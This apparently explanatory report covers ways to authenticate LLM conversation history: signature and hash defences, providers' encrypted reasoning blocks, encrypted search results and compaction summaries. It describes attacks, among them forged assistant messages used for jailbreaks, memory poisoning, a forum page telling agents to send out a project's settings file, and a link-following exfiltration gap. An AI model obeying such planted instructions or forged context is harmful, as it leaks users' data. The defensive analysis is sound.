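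The third step differs from the others because the application is meant to add product information to the query, so *P*ᴀ will differ from *P*ᴜ even when the shop is honest. A signature can show what the user asked, but not whether the shop's additions are fair. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove only that Shield protects the messages and identifies their senders, and rely on experiments to show that it detects attacks accurately and keeps the application useful.

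Shield covers a single exchange, from the user's query to the response. It does not cover long conversations in which the application sends old replies back to the provider, or users who want to deceive the model, as in the jailbreak studies. The provider's signatures would help against such users only if the provider rejected all unsigned assistant messages.

### The coverage theorem of 2026

Giovanny and colleagues study the application's side, where a developer's program, which they call the orchestrator, stores the conversation and rebuilds the prompt at every turn. In their notation, the orchestrator combines *H*(*t*), the stored history before turn *t*, with *P*(*t*), the current prompt, to form *C*(*t*), the context the model reads. Retrieved documents and tool results enter through a separate content channel.

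The attacker can write to at least one of the stored history, the content channel and the current prompt. The attacker also knows how the defence works, but does not have its keys or access to the model's internals. Giovanny and colleagues exclude a malicious orchestrator because the defence depends on the orchestrator to store its reference data. An API client that forges its own history is in the same position as a malicious orchestrator, so the theorem does not protect a provider from its own customers.

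An attack belongs to whichever place must be writable for it to work. The defence has a check for each:

- **History.** After each turn, the program computes a digest of the stored history, a short fixed-length value, using the hash function SHA-256. Before the next turn it computes the digest again. If the two differ, it discards the history, restores the last good copy and records the event.
- **Content.** The program compares each document or tool result with a list of expected sources. It also looks for content that claims a role it does not have.
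- **Current prompt.** A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction to override the model's normal behaviour.

The coverage theorem states that the checks block every attack on the history or the content that works through a single change in a single place, and that no check raises an alarm about a place nobody has tampered with. For the history, the proof is that any edit changes at least one byte, which changes the digest unless the attacker can find two inputs with the same digest, and this should be infeasible with SHA-256. An unchanged history always gives the same digest, so it raises no alarm. The outcome does not depend on what the text means or which model reads it.

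The claim about content is stronger than its proof, which covers only forgeries that show up in the record of where the content came from. If an attacker compromises a real source, the record will be correct but the text will be false, and Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that their check cannot detect this. For the current prompt, they claim only to reduce the damage. They argue that no filter at this level can catch every override without also blocking legitimate instructions, but they describe the argument as informal. They also concede that every single-change attack fits into one of the three categories only because the categories together make up the whole system.

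A second theorem shows the limit of the first. An attacker can split a false claim into several pieces, each harmless alone and from a source with a correct record. The checks examine one piece at a time, so they find nothing wrong, but a model that reads the pieces together may still draw the false conclusion.

The researchers ran 3,249 test conversations in total. In the main ones, which lasted fifteen turns, the attack came at the fifth.

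| What the attacker changed | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 600 |
| Stored history | 126 of 126 on each of two models |
| Stored history and its digest | 0 of 20 |
| Current prompt, with the history check alone | 0 of 20 |
| Record of a document's source | 60 of 60 |
| Role claimed by a document | 60 of 60 |
| Several pieces, each harmless alone | 0 of 120 |

The 126 detections mainly show that the software works, since the proof already guarantees that any edit will be detected. The failure on the third line is more informative, and it occurs because an ordinary hash uses no secret. An attacker who can overwrite the stored digest can therefore compute a new one for the altered history. A MAC would prevent this as long as the attacker did not have the key. But a MAC does not guarantee freshness, so the attacker could still restore an older history along with its tag,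 which would remain valid.

Detecting an edit did not always change the model's behaviour. GLM-4.5-Air accepted the planted falsehood 2.5% of the time without the defence and 2.7% with it, because it rarely accepted the falsehood to begin with. The benefit was clearer in 35 cases of memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false content in what an agent stores for later. The history check reduced acceptance in these cases from 77.1% to 37.1%. The researchers constructed the cases themselves, following the published design of another benchmark.

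The defence also missed its speed target, a median delay of less than 5% per turn. Giovanny and colleagues measured 11.6% on Gemini and 13.8% on GLM, or about half a second and three seconds respectively. They report that the hashing takes microseconds, so most of the delay must have come from something else. They measured the undefended times by sending identical prompts a second time, and a provider's cache may have made those requests faster.

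Like a tag on reasoning, the digest depends only on the stored bytes, so a false reply verifies as well as a true one. This limit is described in the paper's lemma "Integrity is not truth". If the stored history contained a wrong diagnosis of test_auth.py and an attacker replaced it with the right one, verification would fail.

### Should a provider require signatures on every reply?

If a provider attached a tag to every assistant message and rejected any that came back without a valid one, it would block both the invented report about the test suite and the forged promises in the jailbreak studies. The provider would have to store only a key, and it would no longer depend on the model to detect forgeries.

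Honest developers would lose a good deal under a strict signature rule, though. Many use few-shot examples, which are sample questions and answers placed before the real question to show the model what is wanted. A person often writes the answers, so they would have no tag. The developer could move them into the system prompt, but there they would describe a conversation instead of being part of one. Researchers edit replies too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes finished conversations, changes the assistant's messages one at a time and replays the same user messages to see which replies influenced the outcome. The rule would make that experiment impossible through the API.

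Users also have good reason to correct or remove a reply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared conversations that kept the model's earlier replies with ones that started from a fresh prefix, using 48 tasks per model. In 34 model-task pairs, only the fresh version succeeded at the end, while in 5 only the version with the full history did. The effect was not statistically significant for every model, but it suggests that an authentic history can be worse to work from than an edited one. A provider that required authentic histories would keep the model's mistakes in them.

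When a conversation moves to another provider, the new provider cannot check the old one's MACs without the old provider's secret key. Public-key signatures would solve this if the companies agreed on a format and no software along the way changed the signed text, including its whitespace. A valid signature would show only that a competitor's model had written the text, so the new provider would still have to decide whether to give that text the same weight as its own model's output.

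Signing each message separately would also let a client move a genuine "Yes, go ahead" so that it follows a different question. Signing each message together with those before it would prevent this, but changing an early message would then invalidate every reply after it. Correcting a typo in the second message of a fifty-message conversation could make the rest unusable. Anthropic's 2026 checks on the messages before a reasoning block involve the same trade-off.

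The benefit of a strict rule depends on who the forger is. A developer worried about a compromised database or a careless plugin can protect the stored history with a MAC under their own key, and compute a new tag whenever they need to edit the history. Provider signatures are needed when the developer or account holder is the forger. But that person can put the same false claims in a user message, so a signature removes only the extra influence the claims gain from appearing in the assistant's role. This extra influence was probably large in the models Wei and colleagues tested. In Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite it was tiny for planted facts, and the newer figures are inconclusive for forged promises to misbehave.

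A less drastic design would accept both tagged and untagged assistant messages. The provider would check for a tag, and the template would mark untagged messages as written by the client. Few-shot examples, corrections and imported chats would still work. Because a forger could leave the tag off, the model would need training to treat a promise in an untagged message as a claim by the client, not as its own commitment. StruQ's models needed similar training to ignore instructions in a section marked as data.

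On balance, the ordinary uses of editable history are too common to give up for a rule that stops one route to a jailbreak. The argument for editing is much weaker for the model's private reasoning, because few-shot examples and corrections concern the visible reply and hardly anyone needs to write the reasoning behind it. In 2025, providers began to authenticate that reasoning while still letting developers write the replies.

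## Providers begin returning encrypted reasoning blocks, 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering. It was the first model whose reasoning Anthropic returned through its API, and clients received that reasoning as plain text. By the end of the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all returning reasoning that only the provider could decrypt.

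### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the verification token

Each reasoning block from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two main fields, one for the text and one called "signature". Anthropic described the signature as a cryptographic token verifying that Claude had generated the block. The server checked the token whenever a client sent the block back. In the coding example, the client could read all of the model's reasoning about test_auth.py, but it could not change the text and pass the result off as Claude's.

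In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic gave three reasons for showing the model's reasoning. Users could check answers more easily and might trust them more. Researchers could look for contradictions between what a model thought and what it told the user, a method Anthropic had already used to look for deception. Anthropic also found the reasoning interesting to read.

Anthropic added the token for a different reason. It wanted Claude to reason with "minimal internal restrictions" while maintaining its safety standards and its stateless APIs. It had not given the reasoning the character training that shapes Claude's normal answers, so the model could try out wrong or half-finished ideas. Anthropic did not spell out the connection, but it is risky to let clients write whatever they like in a part of the conversation with fewer restrictions. A stateless API has no copy of the block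 to compare with the one a client sends back, so the block has to include proof of its origin.

The API also encrypted part or all of a Claude 3.7 reasoning block if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a passage in it, on a topic such as cyber attacks or dangerous weapons. It returned the encrypted content as a "redacted_thinking" block. Users of Anthropic's own chat application saw a message that the rest of the thought process was not available. The model could still use the hidden passage, because the server decrypted the block when the client returned it. Anthropic argued that such content might be important for producing a harmless answer. A model repairing a login system, for instance, may need to work out how someone could break into it. Anthropic expected to encrypt reasoning rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high.

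### Claude 4 moves the reasoning into the signature

Claude 4 followed in May 2025. Anthropic announced that a smaller model would now summarise long reasoning before the client saw it. It said only about 5% of cases needed this, because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted the raw text for advanced prompt writing could ask the sales department for "Developer Mode".

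The format of the block hardly changed, but the signature field, which had carried proof that the readable text was genuine, now also carried the full reasoning in encrypted form. Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, lists this as a difference between the two generations in *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic also notes that signatures are much longer in Claude 4 and later models, as one would expect if they contain the reasoning.

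Anthropic has since become stricter. Its current documentation says that the readable text is always a summary and that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the model doing the reasoning never receives it. The customer still pays for every token of the full reasoning, so the billed token count does not match the visible text. When Claude 4 came out, Willison called the note about this charge "frustrating" in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*.

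Developers can also turn the summary off. The API then returns a block with an empty text field and a full signature, which Anthropic calls an omitted block. The main benefit is speed, since the server can start sending the answer without first sending any reasoning text. Omitted blocks are now the default on most recent Claude models. They differ from redacted blocks, which Anthropic returns when its safety systems flag something, regardless of the developer's display setting.

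| Block | Readable text | Where the server finds the reasoning | What happens if the client edits the readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 thinking block | Full reasoning | In the readable text | The token no longer matches |
| Summarised block | Summary | In the signature | The API returns an error if the block is in the latest assistant message |
| Omitted block | None | In the signature | The server ignores the added text |
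| Redacted block | None | In an encrypted "data" field | There is no text to edit |

### Reasons for hiding the reasoning

Anthropic had described two risks of readable reasoning when it launched Claude 3.7. Attackers might study the reasoning to design better jailbreaks. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that people would read its thoughts might start to think less predictably or deliberately hide some of them. Anthropic expected both problems to worsen as models improved, and it called the readable reasoning a research preview.

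Anthropic gave shorter explanations for the change three months later. It told reporters that the summaries would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Its documentation mentioned "preventing misuse" but did not specify what kind. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* reported that the summaries were partly meant to protect Anthropic's "competitive advantages".

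The commercial risk is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the stronger model reached its answer. OpenAI's API removes returned reasoning in several situations, such as when a conversation moves to another organisation, and OpenAI now describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

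OpenAI has given other reasons too. In 2025, its guide to the o3 and o4-mini models explained that users saw only summaries of the reasoning "for safety". The gpt-oss models are open, so anyone who runs them can read their raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers who run them not to show this reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions.

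Those two concerns don't explain why the commercial APIs also hide reasoning from developers. A developer already knows the instructions and could filter out harmful passages before showing anything to a user, as OpenAI expects gpt-oss developers to do. Jailbreak research and distillation explain it better, since an attacker or a competitor can open a developer account. Anthropic's Developer Mode fits this explanation, because customers had to apply for access and Anthropic could choose who got to read the raw reasoning.

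Anthropic had good arguments for showing the reasoning. When it is hidden, outside researchers lose a way to look for deception, and users can no longer follow the steps behind an answer. The loss is smaller if the reasoning was never a full account, and Anthropic's own results suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their reasoning. A summary adds another possible source of error, because a second model selects what to leave out.

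In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic suggested a compromise in which it could train a model to answer truthfully when asked about its reasoning, but not to reveal the reasoning by default. Encryption alone cannot stop a model from writing out its internal reasoning in an answer. Anthropic has moved further towards secrecy with some recent Claude models, and the API may refuse requests that try to elicit this reasoning under a category called "reasoning_extraction".

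### A round trip, step by step

Anthropic documents what the client sends and receives but not the cryptography in between. The steps below assume authenticated encryption, which is what Green and Panfilov and colleagues concluded from examining the blocks. In the coding example, a Claude 4 block about test_auth.py would travel as follows:

1. The model generates its reasoning, *R*, and then a call to the read_file tool.
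2. The server encrypts *R* with a secret key *k*, producing a ciphertext *c* and a tag *t*. If the client wants a summary, a second model writes one.
3. The API returns the block. When it streams a response piece by piece, it sends the readable text first and the signature just before the block ends. The server cannot compute a tag for the whole of *R* until the model has finished writing it.
4. The client stores the block with the rest of the conversation.
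5. The client reads test_auth.py and sends everything back, with the file's contents at the end.
6. The server checks the tag. If anyone has changed the encrypted data, the check fails and the API returns an error.
7. The server decrypts *c* and recovers *R*. With authenticated encryption, this is part of the same operation as the check.
8. The chat template puts *R* in the prompt, between the user's message and the tool call. The model reads the file's contents and carries on from its earlier thoughts.

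Let *s* be the readable text in the block, *n* the nonce and *a* the associated data. The server builds the prompt from

Template(prefix, Decrypt(*k*, *n*, *a*, *c*, *t*), tool call, tool result)

and *s* appears nowhere in it. If the client takes an omitted block and writes in the empty field that the test is correct and needs no changes, the model never sees that sentence. It receives *R*, exactly as it wrote it. The server does not have to judge whether the added text is plausible, or even look at it.

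With Claude 3.7, the readable text was the reasoning itself, and the server needed it to build the prompt, so the server had to verify it. For summarised blocks, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists an error stating that blocks in the latest assistant message "cannot be modified". The model would not have received the summary, so this check probably does not protect against forged reasoning, but it may help developers find code that damages blocks. Anthropic does not explain how a stateless server recognises an edited summary, but the server could put a digest of the original summary inside the encrypted data and check the returned summary against it.

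Progress updates, a later type of block, also show that the server uses the encrypted copy. These are short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching the agent. The client gets a summary of each note, but when the client returns the block, the model gets the full note.

According to a comment in the code of *rig-bedrock 0.4.6*, a library for using models through Amazon Bedrock, a reasoning block may arrive with a signature but no text. The library has to pass such a block on. If it dropped the block as empty, the signature would be lost and the next request would fail with the message "Field required".

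### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

When OpenAI's Responses API stores a conversation, the client doesn't need to send the reasoning back. It can send the identifier of either the reasoning item or the previous response, and the server retrieves its own copy. The client cannot alter reasoning that never leaves the server, so no authentication tag is needed.

By May 2025, OpenAI was offering encrypted reasoning items for o3 and o4-mini. They are for requests that OpenAI does not store, either because the developer has turned storage off or because the customer has a Zero Data Retention arrangement. Developers had to ask for the encrypted content in each request, and the API then added an "encrypted_content" field to the reasoning item. OpenAI now includes the field by default whenever it does not store the response.

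At first, developers could have OpenAI store a response or return its encrypted reasoning, but not both. In the forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer was using a background processing mode that required storage. When they asked for the encrypted reasoning too, the API rejected the request because the response was "persisted". The developer wanted a copy so they could move a conversation to another project partway through, or resume it after more than 30 days, when OpenAI might no longer have it stored.

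OpenAI tells developers who manage their own history to return the reasoning items that came with a function call (OpenAI's term for a tool call) along with the function's output. With o3 and o4-mini, the model used this reasoning only until it finished its answer. The API discarded any reasoning returned from earlier turns, so developers could send everything back without working out which items were still useful. Since GPT-5.6, the API has by default also given the model the available reasoning from earlier turns.

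As with Claude, the client can request a readable summary, but the model does not depend on it. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before receiving summaries from the latest models.

### Google's thought signatures

Google puts the encrypted data in a field called "thoughtSignature", attached to a function call or a piece of text in the response. Google's *Thought signatures* defines a thought signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. Google does not specify whether this representation is the complete reasoning or a shorter form of it.

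Google made returning some of these signatures compulsory with Gemini 3, released in November 2025. The first function call in each step of the current turn must have its signature. To find where the turn begins, the server searches back through the history for the latest user message with ordinary content, such as text. A message that only returns a function's result doesn't count. Everything after that user message belongs to the current turn, and each round of function calls within it is a step.

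Suppose the coding agent runs on Gemini 3. The user asks it to fix the test, and the model requests two files at once. After reading them, it edits one and then writes its answer.

| What the model produced | Signature from Google | Must the client return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: read test_auth.py | Yes | Yes |
| Step 1: read auth.py, at the same time | No | There is nothing to return |
| Step 2: edit auth.py | Yes | Yes |
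| Final answer in text | Possibly | No, but Google recommends it |

The request that reports the result of the edit must include both signatures. If either is missing, the API returns a 400 (bad request) error. The error message includes the function call's name and position in the history, and says the call "is missing a thought_signature". The rule applies even at Gemini 3 Flash's minimal thinking setting. When the user sends a new text message, a new turn begins and Google stops validating the signatures on the old calls. Omitting the signature from a text answer never causes an error, but Google warns that the model may perform less well.

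The client must also return each signature on the same part that carried it originally. When the model makes two calls at the same time, the client has to send both calls and then both results. If it puts the first result between the two calls, the API returns a 400 error even though nothing is missing.

Some function calls have no signature because Gemini never made them. A developer may be moving a conversation from another company's model, or may want the history to include a function call that the client ran on its own. Google strongly discourages adding calls this way, but it publishes two dummy values that developers can put in the signature field to skip validation.

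This exception also lets a client use a dummy value for a function call it invented, so a request that passes does not show that Gemini made every call in it. The requirement is still useful against a more common problem, client software that loses signatures by accident. A developer who sees the error can fix the code instead of wondering why the model has become worse at using tools.

### Altered blocks and missing blocks

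The three formats serve much the same purpose, but the rules for returning them differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | "signature", or "data" in a redacted block | "encrypted_content" | "thoughtSignature" |
| What it hides | The full reasoning | The reasoning tokens | A representation of the reasoning |
| When the client must return it | During a turn that uses tools | With function calls, if the client manages the history | With the first function call of each step in the current turn, on Gemini 3 |
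| If it is missing | An error in some cases; otherwise the model continues without it | The model continues without it | A 400 error where the rule applies; elsewhere, possibly worse answers |
| If someone has altered it | An "Invalid signature" error | OpenAI's list of reasons for removing reasoning does not cover this case | Google requires an exact copy, but the error it describes is for a missing signature |

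A tag can reveal a change only in a block that the client sends. If the client deletes the reasoning about test_auth.py and keeps the tool call, the server has no tag to check. The server can detect the deletion only if it has a rule about where blocks must appear or if the rest of the request contains some trace of the missing block.

Google has a rule of this kind for function calls. Anthropic has one for the older manual mode of extended thinking, in which the final assistant turn must start with a reasoning block. It dropped the requirement for adaptive thinking, the mode on its newer models, where Claude decides whether a request needs reasoning. If Claude can make a tool call without reasoning first, the server cannot easily distinguish a genuine call with no reasoning block from one whose reasoning the client has removed.

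Anthropic requires the sequence of consecutive reasoning blocks in the latest assistant message to match what the model generated, and a client that drops one gets the "cannot be modified" error. The remaining blocks presumably contain some information about the sequence, since a stateless server would otherwise have nothing to compare it with. However, Anthropic accepts a history with no reasoning blocks at all, at least on some models, and its troubleshooting guide suggests removing every block and retrying to recover from one kind of signature error.

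Authentication is better at stopping a client from adding false reasoning than from deleting real reasoning. Suppose Claude notices that test_auth.py contains instructions aimed at AI models and decides to ignore them. If the client deletes that reasoning before the next request, Claude still has the file but not its earlier decision, and it may not reach the same decision again.

When a check fails, the provider can reject the whole request or drop the block, both of which keep the suspect reasoning out of the prompt. Rejecting the request stops the application until someone deals with the error. Dropping the block keeps the application running, but the model loses its earlier reasoning and the developer may not notice. Anthropic returns an error for a damaged signature and silently drops blocks that the chosen model cannot read. OpenAI removes reasoning that fails its checks on the model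 or organisation and gives the reason in a field of the response. Both companies added more such checks in 2026, when they began to tie reasoning to its original conversation.

Most of the errors that developers see probably come from mistakes in their own code, not forgery. According to Anthropic, the "cannot be modified" error most often comes from code that keeps only the blocks labelled "thinking" and so discards the redacted ones, or from code that rebuilds the assistant's message instead of returning the original. Anthropic advises developers to send back every block exactly as it arrived. The API determines which blocks the model needs and charges only for those.

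### What the providers have not published

None of the three companies names its cipher in its guide to these blocks. Anthropic calls the signature opaque and tells developers not to interpret or parse it. A practical reason for this is that a provider can change an opaque format without breaking anyone's software. This opacity also prevents customers from checking how well the design protects them.

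The design is unclear even in documentation from Amazon, which resells the models. AWS's *Thinking encryption* matches Anthropic's account that the signature field contains the encrypted reasoning. However, *ReasoningContentBlockDelta* describes the signature as a token that verifies that the model generated the text, and *ReasoningTextBlock* describes it as "a hash of all the messages in the conversation". An ordinary hash uses no secret, so it could not verify that the model generated the text. A signature that covered every message would also detect changes outside the reasoning block, but Anthropic describes a check on earlier messages only for some of its 2026 models.

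One sample signature in Anthropic's guide to Claude 3.7 is clearly a placeholder. It is laid out like a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data, but its readable part begins with a hash whose value is "abc123". The other samples on the page look different.

OpenAI's 2025 guide contains what appears to be real output. The encrypted content starts with the byte 128, followed by eight bytes that decode as 22:27:02 UTC on 11 May 2025, one second after a time contained in the item's identifier. This layout matches Fernet, a public format that combines AES encryption with a MAC. The match does not prove that OpenAI used Fernet, and OpenAI may have changed the format since. Fernet has no field for associated data, so if OpenAI used it, OpenAI would have had to put any account or conversation identifier inside the encrypted message and check it after decryption.

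Even less is public about the keys. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported that in January 2026 genuine blocks were failing the signature check when customers moved between Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each platform worked on its own, so Anthropic advised customers not to mix them. After the fix, blocks from an eight-hour period could still fail on a platform other than the one that issued them. One possible explanation is that a platform had used a key that the others did not have.

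The guides also leave out how often the providers change their keys, whether each customer has a separate key, and how long old blocks can still be decrypted. Someone who saves a conversation for a year has no published assurance that its reasoning will still work. The 2025 documentation does not list what each block's tag covers besides the reasoning, so a customer could only find out whether a copied block would work in another conversation or account by trying it.

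## Encrypted tool results and conversation summaries, 2025–2026

The encryption that protects reasoning works equally well for anything else a provider wants the client to store. In 2025 and 2026, providers applied it to web search results, some program output and the summaries that replace old parts of a conversation. Much of this content comes from outside the model, so a valid tag is weaker evidence that the model should rely on it than it is for reasoning.

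### Who ran the tool

Anthropic's API reference, *Messages*, distinguishes client tools, which the client runs (such as read_file), from server tools, which Anthropic runs (such as web search). Anthropic describes an internal loop for server tools, in which the model may search, read and search again before the client receives any response. The results need checking only when the client sends them back with the next request.

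Identifiers for server tool calls start with "srvtoolu_", according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. The prefix helps software distinguish these calls from other tool calls, but anyone can type it, so it does not prove that Anthropic ran the tool.

A coding agent can run the same test suite in Anthropic's container, an isolated environment on its servers, or in a shell on the user's computer. Anthropic produces the output itself when the tests run in its container. When they run on the user's computer, Anthropic sees only what the client reports, and the client could change "1 failed" to "all passed". Anthropic's *code execution tool* notes that an application can offer both environments and that Claude sometimes confuses them.

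### What a search result contains

Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives the example of a user asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The response contains the search query in plain text, the results, and an answer with citations. The results and citations have these fields:

| Field | Can the client read it? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Result: url and title | Yes | The address and title of the page |
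| Result: page_age | Yes | When the site was last updated |
| Result: encrypted_content | No | The content that Claude needs in later requests |
| Citation: url and title | Yes | The address and title of the cited page |
| Citation: cited_text | Yes | Up to 150 characters from the page |
| Citation: encrypted_index | No | A reference that the client must return in later turns |

If the user asks a follow-up question about Shannon, the client sends all of this back. The server decrypts encrypted_content and restores the search results to the model's context, much as it does with reasoning. If the field is missing or altered, the request fails with a 400 error. Anthropic does not specify whether the server also checks the readable address and title. If it does not, a client could attach a genuine extract to the wrong website.

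Anthropic doesn't explain what encrypted_index contains. In its samples, both encrypted fields appear to use Protocol Buffers, a common format for structured data, with a readable 36-character identifier near the start. Their length values indicate that the encrypted content is about 4,000 bytes long and the index is 143. The content field could therefore hold an extract from the Wikipedia article, but the index has room for little more than a pointer to a passage.

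A citation may point to a source that Anthropic's search tool didn't find, because developers can give Claude their own documents as search results. Anthropic's *Search results* explains that each citation then carries the source and title the developer provided. The API gives a developer's result a plain numerical position, and Anthropic's *Messages* states that this count excludes results from the server's web search. Software that displays citations can use this difference to tell the two kinds of result apart, but a reader who sees only a title and a link cannot.

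A client can also discard the encrypted content. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept only the titles and addresses of search results and had to fetch a page separately to read it. A list of links extracted this way is ordinary text and no longer includes any proof that it came from Anthropic's search.

### Code output

Since February 2026, versions of the search tool have let Claude write code that filters the results before reading them. The code's output may include text from the pages, so leaving it unencrypted would reveal what encrypted_content hides.

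Anthropic's API can return the output of code in encrypted form. The *Class* page in Anthropic's Ruby library reference says this format is for "PFC + web_search results". PFC probably stands for programmatic function calling, in which code calls a tool. The "encrypted_stdout" field contains the program's normal output, while the error output and return code stay readable. Anthropic also defines an input version of the block so the client can send it back. Developers who don't want to store the search results can have the API leave them out of the response once the code has finished with them.

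Ordinary code output is plain text. Anthropic describes no check on it, and tells developers they may modify a paused response to interrupt the conversation. Anthropic could attach a tag to the output of a test suite it ran in its own container, but nothing in its documentation suggests it does.

### Why encrypt a public web page?

Anthropic documents what the encrypted content is for, but not why the client can't read it. In 2025, it told developers to return the field "for citations". The current guide gives the broader purpose of restoring the results in later requests. A readable copy with an authentication tag would serve both purposes.

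Encryption probably protects the integrity of the results, given the 400 error. It would also help keep citations accurate, because a client could otherwise rewrite a page and have Claude cite words that were never on it. But neither benefit requires secrecy, and Anthropic does not encrypt all web text. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool that opens a specific address returns the page's full text unencrypted.

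Licensing would explain the difference. A company that supplies search results may let Anthropic show them to a model but not pass them on to customers in bulk. The 150-character limit on quotations and the encrypted output of filtering code both fit this. Copyright is a weaker explanation, because fetched pages are copyrighted too. Anthropic may also not want customers to use its tool, at $10 per 1,000 searches, as a cheap way to collect web text. All of these reasons are inferences.

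### Summaries of long conversations

A model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can read at once, and the history of a long task eventually becomes too long to fit. Compaction replaces the older turns with a summary. If the provider writes the summary and the API is stateless, the client has to store the summary too.

OpenAI's API had compaction items by December 2025, when seratch (2025) proposed support for them in OpenAI's library for building agents. Compaction put everything in the history except the user's messages into a single encrypted item. OpenAI now describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", and says it carries forward the important state and reasoning. The client can ask for compaction or let the server start it when the history reaches a set length. After automatic compaction, the client may delete everything before the latest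 item.

Others have adopted the same design. In April 2026, Open Responses (2026), a shared specification for APIs of this type, added a compaction item with a required encrypted field. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also tells developers not to parse or modify its version, according to a copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

Anthropic's conversation summaries are readable. Its *Compaction overview* compares two kinds of compaction, both in beta. In the older kind, from January 2026, the API writes a summary when the conversation passes a threshold. The example in AWS's *Compaction* shows the summary as plain text with no signature. In the newer kind, from September 2026, the developer requests a summary, and the API returns it as plain text with a signature. If anyone changes the text, the next request fails with a "does not match its signature" error.

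Developers can still write their own summary and send it as an ordinary message, so the signature only stops a client from presenting its own text as Claude's summary. The signed block can also take the place of the deleted messages when the API checks later reasoning against its prefix, which a developer's own summary can't do.

With OpenAI's design, the developer cannot see what the summary kept. Suppose the user said early on that the agent must not change test_auth.py, and after compaction the agent changes it. The model may have ignored the rule, or the summary may have omitted it. The developer cannot tell which happened, even with a saved copy of the original messages.

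OpenAI lets developers add a tool partway through a conversation, and automatic compaction stores the tool's definition inside the encrypted item. The model can keep calling the tool after it disappears from the readable request, so someone auditing requests by their tool lists could miss it. Compaction that the developer requests does not carry these definitions over. Anthropic records changes to the tools in a readable field called "tool_changes", which the signature covers.

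Opaque items are also hard to repair. LoGic142, in *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error*, reported that OpenAI's API had rejected an item it had issued itself, because the item was about 17.6 million characters long and the limit was about 10.5 million. The developer could not shorten the item without breaking it. Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction*, a proposal for a common way to report compaction, notes that some agents provide a summary users can read while others provide only an encrypted result, so agent software has had to handle both.

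A valid summary can still contain forged material. If a client invents an assistant message and then requests compaction, the provider's model will summarise that message along with the rest of the conversation, and the provider will encrypt or sign the result. Before compaction, an investigator could see that the message had no proof of origin, but afterwards its content is part of a block that the provider issued.

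Custom instructions worsen this problem because a developer could use them to dictate the summary's content. In the newer kind of compaction, Anthropic runs a classifier on the instructions before Claude receives them. Anthropic refuses the request if the classifier flags them and returns an error if the classifier is unavailable. AWS does not give the reason for the check, but without it a developer could more easily get text of their choosing signed.

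### A genuine result with a hostile instruction

Suppose the coding agent searches for the error message from test_auth.py. One result is a real forum page whose author has added a sentence telling AI agents to send the project's settings file to an outside address.

The model reads this sentence during the first request, before the server encrypts the result. When the client returns the result in the next request, the server correctly finds it unaltered, and the model reads the sentence again. If the provider later compacts the conversation, the instruction may also appear in the summary, where it could look like part of the task.

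Encryption prevents developers from scanning web search results for planted instructions, and cutting an instruction out causes a 400 error. Developers can block particular websites from the search, but that only helps with sites already known to be a problem.

Knowing where the text came from still lets an investigator rule out a forged search result and concentrate on the page. It also lets the provider label the text as tool output and train the model to give it less authority than the user's messages, although StruQ's models sometimes followed instructions in text that was correctly marked as data.

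Provenance is more dependable when ordinary software acts on it without relying on the model's judgment. As of June 2026, Anthropic's fetch tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in a user's message, a client tool's result, or an earlier search or fetch. If the forum page tricked the agent into putting the contents of the settings file into a web address and trying to open it, the tool would refuse because Claude had made up the address.

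In July, Willison (2026) described a gap in the rule. Ayush Paul had found that a fetched page could supply further links for Claude's chat application to open, and that which links it opened could reveal private information. His test site obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The software had correctly recorded that the links came from an earlier fetch, but the attacker had written the page that contained them. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

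### Could the tool's operator sign the result?

A model provider can't vouch for the output of a client-run tool, but sometimes another party can. For example, if an agent's client looks up a software package in a public registry, the registry could attach a public-key signature to its reply. The provider could then verify that the client had not changed the reply.

The signature would need to cover the query as well as the reply, or the client could attach a genuine reply about one package to a query about another. It should also cover the time and the identifier of the tool call, so that the provider can recognise an old reply. Many clients shorten long results before sending them to the model, which would invalidate the signature. The provider would also have to decide which registries' keys to trust.

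The provider can also contact the operator directly, as OpenAI does with hosted servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The result doesn't pass through the client, so OpenAI knows which server sent it without needing the operator's signature. However, the developer supplies the server's address and could be running the server too.

Some agent software already authenticates its own records. *Context compaction* describes how Bernstein, an open-source program for coordinating agents, records each compaction in a receipt. The receipts are chained with HMAC, a type of MAC built from a hash function, which makes missing or altered receipts detectable. Because the person running Bernstein holds the key, the receipts help that person audit the agents but give a model provider no independent evidence.

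No outside operator can confirm the contents of test_auth.py, so any signature on them would come from the client that the provider is trying to check.

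## Experiments replay reasoning blocks outside their conversations, May–August 2026

The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing whether reasoning blocks would work outside their original conversations. He published his results on 29 May 2026 in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, and a larger study followed in August.

### Green's replays

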